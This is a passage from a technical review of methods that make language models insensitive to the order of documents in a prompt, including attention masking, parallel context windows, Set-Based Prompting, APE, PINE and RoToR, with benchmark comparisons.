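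Changing the rotation in every layer could also harm abilities unrelated to long prompts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LPES lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 49.9% to 49.0% and StableBeluga's from 51.5% to 51.3%. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, both models lost less than 0.2 points. These losses are small, but Vicuna's MMLU loss is a quarter the size of its gain in question answering.

### Why the baselines disagree

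Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B with and without Ms-PoE on 50 key-value pairs with 500 samples, as did Wang, Ding and colleagues. They agree on the model's accuracy with Ms-PoE but not on its accuracy without it.

| Vicuna-7B | Unchanged | Ms-PoE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval, Zhang and colleagues | 36.2 | 80.0 | 43.7 |
| Key-value retrieval, Wang, Ding and colleagues | 79.6 | 83.3 | 3.7 |
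| Question answering, Zhang and colleagues | 61.1 | 65.0 | 3.9 |
| Question answering, Wang, Ding and colleagues | 59.9 | 63.4 | 3.4 |

The two key-value baselines are close for the first pair, at 92.0% and 95.2%, but are 8.0% and 79.0% for a pair about 60% of the way through the list. With 500 samples, a 71-point difference is too large to be random variation, so the set-ups must have differed. The papers may have used different Vicuna releases, prompt wording or scoring rules.

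The length of the prompt is another plausible cause. In the test by Chen, Lv and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat's peak accuracy fell from 79.8% to 47.6% when the list grew from 40 to 50 pairs. At this length, a slightly longer prompt format could lower the baseline by tens of points. Compression makes the prompt effectively shorter for the model, so it could restore most of that loss. This would explain why both papers find about 80% with Ms-PoE. Much of the 43.7-point gain would then come from better handling of long inputs rather than from less position bias.

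In question answering, the two papers report very similar gains for Vicuna, but the bias they measure in the unchanged model differs, with a gap of 7.4 points in one and 15.0 in the other. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat conflict more directly, since Zhang and colleagues report an improvement from Ms-PoE and Lin and colleagues report a small loss.

Gains from different papers therefore cannot be used to rank the methods. In key-value retrieval on Vicuna, LPES gained 12.5 points, while Ms-PoE gained far more than that in one paper and less than a third as much in the other.

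## What happens when documents are kept from attending to one another?

Rescaling or merging rotary encodings leaves the causal mask in place, so the output still depends on the order of the documents. The simplest way to remove that dependence is to mask attention between documents and start every document at the same position. This requires no training, but the model can no longer use one document while encoding another.

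### The mask and the position numbers

Suppose a prompt has seven tokens: an instruction S, a document A of two tokens, a document B of three tokens, and a question Q. In the table, each row is a token that attends and each column is a token it might attend to, with position numbers in brackets. A 1 marks allowed attention, and a cross marks attention that the ordinary causal mask would allow but the new mask blocks.

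| | S (1) | A1 (2) | A2 (3) | B1 (2) | B2 (3) | B3 (4) | Q (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S (1)** | 1 | | | | | | |
| **A1 (2)** | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| **A2 (3)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| **B1 (2)** | 1 | × | × | 1 | | | |
| **B2 (3)** | 1 | × | × | 1 | 1 | | |
| **B3 (4)** | 1 | × | × | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| **Q (5)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both documents start at position 2, and the question takes the position right after the longer one. Putting B before A reorders the rows and columns, but each token still attends to the same tokens at the same distances. For example, the question is three positions from A1 in either order.

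Blocking attention between documents does not remove position bias by itself, because ordinary numbering still gives tokens different positions when the documents are reordered. With A first, A1 is at position 2 and Q at position 7, a distance of five. With B first, A1 moves to position 5 and the distance falls to two. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where RoPE turned vectors by 30 degrees per token, a query and key that are identical before rotation have a dot product of −0.87 at distance five and 0.5 at distance two. Wang and colleagues used this kind of blocking to separate the effects of the mask and RoPE. They also tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge of reasoning answers. Even with blocking, the model's accuracy differed by 23 points depending on whether the better answer came first or second.

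Resetting the positions is not enough either if the ordinary causal mask stays, since that mask alone makes the order of the segments matter.

### Parallel context windows

The construction first served to fit more text into models with short inputs. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, split a long context into $B$ windows that cannot attend to one another. If the model has $N$ trained positions and the question needs $T$ of them, each window can use $C = N - T$. The token in place $i$ then gets the position

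$$p(i) = \begin{cases} \big((i-1) \bmod C\big) + 1 & \text{if } i \le BC \\ i - (B-1)\,C & \text{if } i > BC . \end{cases}$$

If the model has 2,048 positions and the question takes 48 tokens, each window can hold 2,000 tokens, so three windows let the model read 6,000 tokens of context. Positions restart at 1 in each window, and the question starts at position 2,001.

Ratner and colleagues mainly tested in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples of a task followed by a new case. They filled each of three windows with as many examples as would fit. On classification tasks with more than six classes, this raised average accuracy by 7.4 to 8.7 points in the three Jurassic-1 models (7 to 178 billion parameters) and by 2.3 to 7.1 points in four LLaMA models. With six classes or fewer, most differences were small.

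We can infer little about position bias from these gains, because the parallel version used three times as many examples as the baseline. It was also only partly order-invariant. Swapping whole windows has no effect, but each window held many examples, whose order still mattered. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, add that the comparison omitted a simple alternative, a weighted sum of separate predictions, which they found to be a strong baseline.

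### Why many parallel segments distort attention

When ten documents are processed in parallel, they share the same positions, so each position holds ten tokens instead of the one it held in training. All ten documents are close to the question, whereas in an ordinary prompt only one is next to it, so a preference for recent tokens applies to all of them at once. Each document also has its own first token, which can act as an attention sink.

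When there are many documents, the softmax leaves little weight for the question itself. If the exponentiated scores of the question's tokens add up to 1, and those of each document do too, the question gets half of the attention with one document. It gets 1/11, or 9%, with ten documents and less than 5% with twenty.

Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Prompting*, correct this by counting the question's tokens $M$ times when there are $M$ groups of examples:

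$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \begin{cases} M\,e^{s_{ij}} & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the question} \\ e^{s_{ij}} & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to a group of examples.} \end{cases}$$

In the ten-document example, the question's total rises to 10 and its share returns to one half. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy was much lower without the factor and that setting it to $M$ worked better than using nearby values.

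They also align the groups at the end instead of the start. In the seven-token example, A would take positions 3 and 4 so that both documents end next to the question. This is also compatible with order invariance, because a document's position depends on its length but not on its place in the list. In a test on five tasks, the best form of this alignment raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model from 70.9 to 72.5, but barely changed the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Fairseq project.

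Structured prompting increased accuracy when it gave models more examples. On ten tasks, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM averaged 75.9% with one full context of examples and 77.4% with five parallel groups. But the most relevant test for order invariance put a single example in each group, so that the order of the examples could not affect the output. Hao and colleagues report that this worked with a 1.3-billion-parameter model but not with a 13-billion-parameter one. They suspect that larger models gain more from reading examples in sequence. Their other results do not fully fit that explanation, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply when they divided the same examples among more and shorter groups.

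### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, made order invariance the goal. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, applies the mask and position numbers of the seven-token example to any part of a prompt that the user marks as a set. Let $i$ and $j$ be the positions of two tokens, and $k$ and $f$ the segments they belong to, with $\varnothing$ for a token outside the set. The first token may attend to the second when

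$$M^{k,f}_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and } (k = f \text{ or } k = \varnothing \text{ or } f = \varnothing) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula only checks whether two labels are equal or absent. Renaming segment 1 as segment 2 therefore has no effect. The proof considers a token's place relative to the set:

- **Before the segments.** The token attends only to itself and to earlier text outside the set. The mask hides every segment from it, so their order cannot matter.
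- **Inside a segment.** The token attends to the text before the set and to its own segment up to that point. The positions of these tokens are the same wherever the segment stands in the list.
- **After the segments.** The token attends to every segment. Reordering them changes only the order in which attention adds up the weighted values, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Each token's attention output in the first layer is therefore the same whatever order the segments are in. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the second layer receives the same vectors, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Every token the model generates comes after the segments, so the last case applies to it.

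On a computer, rounding makes a sum depend very slightly on the order of its terms, and these errors can accumulate over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), who train models with a related design in *Set-LLM*, note that exact invariance requires running the model at higher numerical precision, which makes it slower.

The prompt itself must not reveal an order either. Labelling the options A to D would reveal one, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues put each multiple-choice option in quotation marks without a letter or number. This slightly lowered accuracy even in the unchanged models.

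### Whether shared positions are enough

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that shared positions already guarantee invariance, and that the new mask is needed only to preserve quality. This is true if the causal rule uses position numbers, so that a token can attend to any token with the same or a lower number. In the seven-token example, A1 and B1 would then attend to each other. But ordinary software applies the rule by order in the sequence, so the later document can attend to the earlier one but not the reverse.

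Their own experiment supports this. On 20 MMLU subjects, they changed only the positions or only the mask and compared results with the options in normal and reverse order. Changing only the mask reduced the variation much more than changing only the positions. If shared positions had been sufficient in the tested software, changing the positions would have removed the variation completely.

The argument that the mask protects quality is based on the fact that training never puts several tokens at one position. If three segments started at position 2 with no mask between them, the first token of each segment would attend to four tokens, three of them at position 2, including itself. With the mask, only the tokens after the segments attend to several tokens at the same position.

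A more serious problem is that segments with shared positions can be mixed up, because only the mask between them records which words belong together. In an example adapted from Egressy and Stühmer, one prompt contains the segments "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". With shared positions, "great" and "awful" have the same position number in both prompts. If the mask also depends only on position number, nothing connects "great" to one city more than to the other, so the model must give both prompts the same answer. Egressy and Stühmer make this point about a mask that lets all prompt tokens attend to one another, but it also applies to a mask based only on position number.

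### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-2, four versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, two versions of Llama 3 8B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used MMLU and 9,741 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They ran each unchanged model with the options in normal and reversed order, then calculated the share of questions it answered correctly in both orders and the share it answered correctly in at least one. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell between these two shares for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. The MMLU results were similar.

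Falling inside this range is an easy standard to meet. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly in both orders, another 10% only in the normal order and another 10% only in the reverse. Its accuracy is 60% in either order, but the range runs from 50% to 70%. A method that scored 52% would fall inside the range despite losing 8 points of accuracy.

A stricter test on MMLU ran some of the models on all 24 orders of the four options. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 accuracies, so it lost little or no accuracy compared with a typical order. For Llama 3, it scored about as low as the worst order, so a user who picked an order at random would nearly always do better with the unchanged model. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) also found a clear drop for Llama-2-7b-chat and reversed it by training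 on prompts in the new format.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three causes: the model performs less computation, tokens in one option have no information about the others, and the unfamiliar positions produce vectors unlike those in training. The last may matter most for models trained to follow instructions. With ordinary prompting, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered clearly more MMLU questions correctly in at least one order than the base model did, but with Set-Based Prompting the two scored almost the same. Set-Based Prompting seems to make the model process text in a way that its instruction training did not cover.

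Results on other tasks were mixed. In a test of financial sentiment, the prompt held four labelled examples, one of which had a different label from the rest and came first or last. Treating the examples as a set often gave higher accuracy than the unchanged model, even when the unchanged model was credited with every case it got right in at least one order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also repeated Liu and colleagues' question-answering test with ten documents, processing them separately or in two to five groups. Moderate grouping worked better than separating all ten, but it means the model is no longer fully invariant to document order.

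### What separate reading costs

Separated segments can still contribute to the same answer, because the question and the generated words attend to all of them. The model loses only the ability to interpret one segment using another. How much this matters depends on the task, as Ratner and colleagues found with HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents. They gave two Jurassic-1 models ten documents, two of them relevant, either in one sequence or split into five windows of two. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

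| Type of question | 7.5B, in sequence | 7.5B, parallel | 17B, in sequence | 17B, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 15.3 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| Bridge | 21.6 | 16.5 | 27.1 | 24.0 |

Parallel reading raised scores on comparison questions by 6 to 8 points. If the question is which of two basketball players played for more teams, the model can find each number without the other document and compare them at the end. Scores fell by 3 to 5 points on bridge questions, such as when the singer of Radiohead was born. One document names the singer as Thom Yorke and another gives Yorke's date of birth, but the model can't identify the second document as relevant without already having the name. If documents were assigned to windows at random, the two relevant ones sometimes shared a window, so the loss might be larger with one document per window.

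Writing out intermediate steps should help with bridge questions, because once the model has written "Thom Yorke", it can search all the documents for that name as it generates the next words. Yet *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* reports that parallel windows made step-by-step reasoning worse on HotpotQA, as models misunderstood questions and drew false inferences. Separating the documents is therefore probably not the only problem. Distorted attention could also make the model follow the question less closely.

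When Wang and colleagues had two models choose the better of two responses on the RewardBench test, parallel windows and structured prompting scored 3 to 6 points below the unchanged models. Judging whole responses may require checking one against the other step by step, which these methods prevent. Blocking attention without resetting the positions gave similar average scores, so the shared positions seem to have caused little of the loss. Both methods also did clearly worse than the unchanged Llama-3-70B-Instruct at answering questions from 10 or 20 documents. Only one document contained the answer, so the lack of attention between documents is a less obvious explanation for that result.

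The evidence so far favours separate reading for labelled examples and for facts that the model can extract independently, but counts against it for chains of facts and for judging whole responses. Putting the question before the documents would let the model use the question when reading each document, but it would not supply the missing name in a bridge question.

### Adaptive parallel encoding

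Separate reading also lets a system process each document once, store the results, and reuse them in any combination. When documents are read in one sequence, the keys and values that a model saves for each token depend on all the preceding text, so those saved for a document are valid only when the same text comes before it. Yang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *APE*, calculate that storing the keys and values for every order of just ten 256-token passages would take 22 petabytes for Llama-3-8B.

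Adaptive parallel encoding (APE) is designed mainly for speed and reuse. With 128,000 tokens of context, it made reading and answering together up to 4.5 times faster. It needs no training, and it keeps the documents interchangeable because it treats them all alike.

APE tries to restore the distribution of attention that the model would have in an ordinary prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the keys of first tokens point in nearly the same direction in different texts, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This helps to explain why separately computed keys are comparable at all. The main discrepancies were at the start of each document and close to the question, and APE makes three adjustments:

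1. It puts the same prefix, such as the system's instructions or a few line breaks, before every document and keeps only one copy. The unusual first tokens then appear once instead of once per document.
2. It divides the scores of document tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1, which concentrates attention on the tokens with the highest scores.
3. It applies a scaling factor $S$ below 1 to correct the total weight of the documents, which the temperature has changed.

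If $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j/T}$ is the sum over all document tokens, the weight of document token $j$ before normalisation is

$$w_j = e^{s_j/T}\, Z^{\,S-1},$$

so the documents' total weight is $Z^S$. The prefix, the question and the generated words keep their ordinary weights $e^{s_j}$.

For example, suppose five document tokens have scores of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Without adjustment, the first token gets 40% of the documents' attention, and their total weight is 18.3. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's share to 65%, but it also raises the total to 84.2, which would take attention away from the question. With $S = 0.66$, the total falls back to about 18.6 and the first token keeps its 65%.

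Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each step on prompts with five or eight solved examples and averaged the results over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parallel encoding | 38.3 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| With shared prefix | 50.4 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
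| With prefix and temperature | 51.2 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| With all three adjustments | 53.6 | 72.6 | 66.6 |

The shared prefix alone added 12 points on GSM8K. The solved examples in that task are independent problems, so duplicated first tokens, rather than the lack of attention between examples, caused much of the loss from parallel encoding. With all three steps, the models kept 93% of their ordinary accuracy on these tasks, and the remaining gap was largest on GSM8K.

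The loss was smaller in conversational question answering from up to five retrieved passages. With identical passages, the average score over five tasks fell by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points for three retrieval systems, listed from weakest to strongest, which left 97 to 98% of the ordinary score.

APE sometimes beats ordinary processing, but often when it is given more text. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on the LongBench test from 37.6 to 39.6, but with 20 passages of 4,000 words, compared with 20 passages of 200 words for the ordinary version. In a fairer comparison on four retrieval tasks, where both methods were given the same 128,000-token inputs, APE scored higher on two tasks and lower on two, with differences between 0.5 and 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to having every passage near the question, which is plausible for inputs long enough that the model has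 trouble using passages in the middle.

The right prefix length, $T$ and $S$ depend on the length, number and content of the documents. Yang and colleagues search for these settings on a small set of validation examples, and they name this sensitivity as the method's main limitation.

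## How does bidirectional attention between documents remove the effect of their order?

Methods that keep documents apart treat them equally because no document can attend to any other. Letting every document attend to every other also treats them equally, and lets the model use one document to interpret another. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments separated the effect of the mask from that of RoPE, built a method of this kind, called PINE (position-invariant inference), that needs no training. The main difficulty is numbering the positions, since two documents that attend to each other can't each come after the other in a single sequence. PINE therefore makes a document's position depend on which token is attending to it.

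### How PINE assigns positions

PINE replaces the ordinary attention computation in every head of every layer with these steps:

1. Let each document token attend to the text before the documents, to all tokens of the other documents, and to its own document up to and including itself. Attention is thus bidirectional between documents and causal within each one. Text outside the documents keeps the ordinary causal mask.
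2. Compute attention weights from the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them, so that the weights depend only on content:
$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$
3. Add up these weights to get the importance of document $E$ to document $D$, and divide by the number of tokens in $E$:
$$\mathrm{Imp}(D,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{j\in E} a_{ij}.$$
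4. When the tokens of $D$ are the queries, give $D$ the last positions. Put the other documents before it, with the most important one nearest.
5. For each token after the documents, including each generated token, compute separate importance scores and rank all the documents in the same way.
6. Apply RoPE with these positions and compute attention as usual.

When computing attention from a document's tokens, the method places that document last, because the model was not trained to attend to later positions. It places the more important of the other documents closer, so RoPE's bias toward nearby tokens favors the documents whose content best matches those tokens.

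Dividing the attention a document receives by its length prevents long documents from ranking highly just because they have more tokens. If a 100-token document receives 0.30 of a token's attention and a 20-token document receives 0.10, the averages are 0.003 and 0.005, so the shorter document ranks higher. When Wang and colleagues used summed attention instead, the models' position bias turned into a length bias. Using each document's highest attention weight was noticeably less accurate than averaging.

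### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with one system token S, three documents of two tokens each, and one generated token. Ordinary inference numbers these tokens from 1 to 8. For D1, D2 is more important than D3; for D2, D3 is more important than D1; and for D3, D1 is more important than D2. For the generated token, D2 is the most important, followed by D3 and then D1. PINE then uses the positions below, where each row is the text that attends and each column is the text it attends to.

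| | S | D1 | D2 | D3 | Generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 1 | 6–7 | 4–5 | 2–3 | |
| **D2** | 1 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 4–5 | |
| **D3** | 1 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–7 | |
| **Generated token** | 1 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 4–5 | 8 |

The first token of D1 can attend to all four tokens of D2 and D3, but not to the second token of D1, so word order within D1 is preserved.

If the user enters the documents in the order D3, D1, D2 instead, the table becomes:

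| | S | D3 | D1 | D2 | Generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D3** | 1 | 6–7 | 4–5 | 2–3 | |
| **D1** | 1 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 4–5 | |
| **D2** | 1 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–7 | |
| **Generated token** | 1 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 8 |

The rows and columns are in a different order, but the numbers for every pair of documents are the same as before. For example, in both tables the second token of D1 is at position 7 when it attends to the first token of D2 at position 4, a distance of three. In ordinary inference, D1 could not attend to D2 in either of these orders. In the order D2, D3, D1 it could, but the distance would be five.

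### Why the order cannot affect the output

The second table assumes that the importance scores stay the same when the documents move. Wang and colleagues prove this by induction over the layers:

1. The first layer receives vectors that depend only on the words.
2. Suppose the vectors entering some layer do not depend on the order of the documents. The layer's queries, keys and values do not depend on it either, because the layer computes them from one token at a time.
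3. The importance scores use only these queries and keys, so the ranking and the positions are the same for every order.
4. The mask allows each token to attend to the same set of tokens for every order.
5. Each attention output is therefore a sum of the same values with the same weights.
6. The rest of the layer adds no order, so the next layer also receives vectors that do not depend on it. The argument then repeats up to the last layer.

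The proof needs both changes. If the causal mask remained, D1 could attend to D2 only when D2 came first, and step 4 would fail. If the documents kept their positions from the prompt, step 3 would fail. A single unmodified head would also break the proof, because its output becomes part of the tokens' vectors, which all later layers use to compute their importance scores.

### Judging pairs of responses

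Wang and colleagues tested PINE as a judge on the 23 datasets of RewardBench. The importance ranking matters less with only two responses, because PINE places each response last for its own queries and the other response must come before it. The ranking affects only the text after the responses, including the model's explanation and verdict.

The table shows accuracy in percent on the reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code, and the average over all four categories.

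| Model | Reasoning, better response first | Reasoning, better response second | Reasoning, random order | Reasoning, PINE | All, random order | All, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 48.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
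| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 81.1 | 82.9 |

Compared with random order, PINE raised reasoning accuracy by 4 to 12 points in eight of the nine models. Over all categories, most models gained 1 to 5 points, but Qwen1.5-72B lost a point. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained, since without PINE it did only as well as the 32B version.

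The scores for the two fixed orders are harder to interpret. A randomly ordered test shows each pair in one of the two orders, so its score should be close to the mean of the two fixed-order scores. For four models, however, the reasoning score in random order is below both. Different weighting may explain part of this gap. The random-order and PINE scores give mathematics and code equal weight, but the benchmark has about twice as many code pairs, which the larger models judge more accurately. Weighting every pair equally brings the random-order score within a point of the fixed-order mean for five of the nine models, though not for Llama-3-8B. The random-order column is therefore a safer comparison for PINE.

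Most of the other methods were much less accurate in the same test.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | Llama-3-8B, all | Qwen1.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen1.5-7B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, random order | 65.3 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Attention between responses blocked | 55.9 | 61.9 | 51.4 | 56.8 |
| Parallel context windows | 56.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Structured prompting | 55.4 | 60.8 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
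| Both orders, averaged | 69.0 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| PINE | 73.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

PINE beat the three masked methods by at least 9 points on reasoning. Averaging the results of both orders is the more demanding comparison, because it also removes the effect of order and its two ordinary runs take about as long as PINE. PINE beat averaging by 4 to 5 points on reasoning but by less than a point overall.

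With many segments, averaging over every order is impractical. A common shortcut is to average over rotations, which takes only one run per segment. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that this leaves some order effects in place. Rotating A, B, C gives B, C, A and C, A, B. Across these three orders, each segment occupies every position once, but if the end is joined to the start, B always follows A and C always follows B. Any effect that depends on this direction remains after averaging. Adding reversed orders removes it. In the paper's tests, the share of answers that changed was 4.3 to 7.8 points lower with carefully chosen sets of this kind than with rotation. PINE needs only one run, however many segments there are.

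### Retrieval, mathematics and molecules

In question answering with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary inference with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20, averaged over all positions of the document containing the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable when there are many documents. All the masked methods did much worse than PINE.

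In the same test, keeping the bidirectional mask but replacing PINE's position rule with the prompt's own positions for the keys lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by 1.5 points with 20 documents. Reversing the rule, so that the most important document was farthest away, also lowered accuracy. Most of PINE's advantage over the masked methods therefore comes from letting the documents attend to one another. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who don't need exact invariance could skip the sorting.

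Two smaller tests used segments other than documents. The first used 95 school mathematics problems in which some conditions can be reordered. PINE raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points for Qwen1.5-7B and 5.3 for Qwen1.5-110B, which is only 12 and 5 more correct answers, and the second gain could easily be due to chance. In the other test, a small Llama model trained for the task generated molecules from six desired properties, listed in random order. PINE brought the molecules closer to the requested values for five of the six properties.

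### Why invariance does not raise the average

Order invariance removes the difference in accuracy between the best and worst document orders, but the proof doesn't determine how high the resulting accuracy is. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with 20 documents.

| Place of the answer document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
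| Unchanged | 72.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| PINE | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 59.2 |

PINE raised the lowest accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy at the first position by 13 points. The average over the five measured positions fell from 60.3% to 59.1%. That average gives the first position a weight of one fifth, although it is only one of 20 positions. If accuracy changes linearly between the measured positions, the unmodified model's average over all 20 is 59.0%, almost the same as PINE's. For a user who doesn't know where the answer is, PINE would make accuracy more predictable but not higher.

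The same reasoning applies when a model judges which of two responses is better. Suppose it chooses the better response in both orders for a share $c$ of the pairs, and changes its choice with the order for a share $f$. Its average accuracy over the two orders is $c + f/2$. An order-invariant method that keeps the model's choices on all other pairs must make a single choice for each unstable pair, so its accuracy can be anywhere from $c$ to $c + f$. It beats the average only if it chooses correctly for more than half of the unstable pairs.

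On RewardBench, this varies by task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed its choice on 15.2% of the reasoning pairs and on 16.0% of the pairs in Chat-Hard, a category of difficult conversations. PINE raised the model's accuracy by 8.7 points on reasoning but lowered it by 0.9 points on Chat-Hard. Accuracy on Chat-Hard fell in eight of the nine models. Wang and colleagues examined the errors in Chat-Hard and the safety category and found that models followed instructions less well. Some answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses, or gave their verdict in the wrong format. On safety prompts, the models also put too much weight on helpfulness.

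PINE can also score higher than the unchanged model does with its best document order. In Yoon and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10 documents, the unchanged model scored between 50.2% and 54.7% depending on the answer's position, while PINE scored about 59% at every position. Removing the effect of order cannot explain all of this gain. Attention between the documents could plausibly explain the rest, but so could a change in how the model words its answers, because the test accepts any response that contains the right answer.

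### Running time and tied scores

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference to judge two responses and about eight times as long to answer questions from 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, which still processed some steps in a loop. PINE needed little extra memory, since the 70-billion-parameter model ran on the same three GPUs as before.

They estimate the additional computation at $O(nk \log k)$ for $n$ tokens and $k$ documents, because each token has to sort the documents. Yoon and colleagues also count the attention that PINE computes without RoPE to get the importance scores, and this grows with the square of the prompt length. PINE also adds computation during generation, because it has to rotate saved keys again. Models normally save each key after rotating it, but in PINE a document's position can differ between heads and change with every generated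 token.

Exact invariance also requires every document to have a different importance score. Attention values computed without RoPE fall in a narrow range, and the common 16-bit number format bfloat16 often rounds different values to the same number. Yoon and colleagues found only 17.3 distinct scores on average among 30 documents. If the software breaks ties by prompt order, the output depends on that order again. In their test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PINE's accuracy varied between 53.7% and 54.8% as the answer document moved among 30 positions.

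### One ranking for the whole model

RoToR, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, keeps PINE's mask but replaces its many rankings with one. It sorts the documents once by a rule that does not depend on their order in the prompt, then uses that ranking in every layer and head. They tested three rules:

- **Text:** sort the documents as in a dictionary, but by the model's token numbers instead of letters.
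- **Relevance:** sort by scores from MonoT5, a separate model that rates how well a passage matches a question.
- **Frequency:** sort as in the text rule, after renumbering the tokens by how rare they are.

Each document must still come last when its own tokens are the queries, so RoToR treats the ranking as circular. If the ranking is D1, D2, D3, the positions in the eight-token example are as follows.

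| | S | D1 | D2 | D3 | Generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 1 | 6–7 | 2–3 | 4–5 | |
| **D2** | 1 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 2–3 | |
| **D3** | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | |
| **Generated token** | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 |

The tokens after the documents always use the plain ranking, as they would in an ordinary prompt. Yoon and colleagues argue that this keeps the model closer to its training than PINE does, which changes positions between layers, heads and tokens. The text rule also removes the extra attention computation and produces ties only between identical documents.

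The table gives average accuracies (in percent) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the question-answering test, calculated from the scores at three, five or seven places.

| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Parallel context windows | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| RoToR, text | 61.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
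| RoToR, relevance | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| RoToR, frequency | 61.1 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

RoToR's lead over PINE grew from about 3 points with 10 documents to at least 5 with 30. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the text rule led PINE by about 2 points with both 10 and 20 documents. RoToR was also faster, taking 8.9 seconds per question on 2,655 questions with 30 documents, compared with 15.7 for PINE. It took 23% less time than PINE with 10 documents and 10% less with four answer options.

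The advantage did not hold with Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and 30 documents, where the text rule averaged 44.7%, less than PINE (46.4%) and the unchanged model (47.0%). The relevance rule reached 50.6%, so a good ranking can matter more than a consistent one. On Mintaka, a test in which models answer questions from 30 or 50 short facts, RoToR beat PINE by about 1 to 2 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shuffling the facts lowered the unchanged model's accuracy by less than a point, so there was little order dependence to remove.

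Sorting documents by their text also shows that an order-invariant model can still treat documents unequally. The document that ranks last is always nearest to the question, wherever the user puts it, so position bias becomes a bias based on how documents begin. Reversing the text ranking lowered the Llama model's average by 1.4 points with 30 documents, even though neither ranking is related to relevance.

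### Sorting the prompt itself

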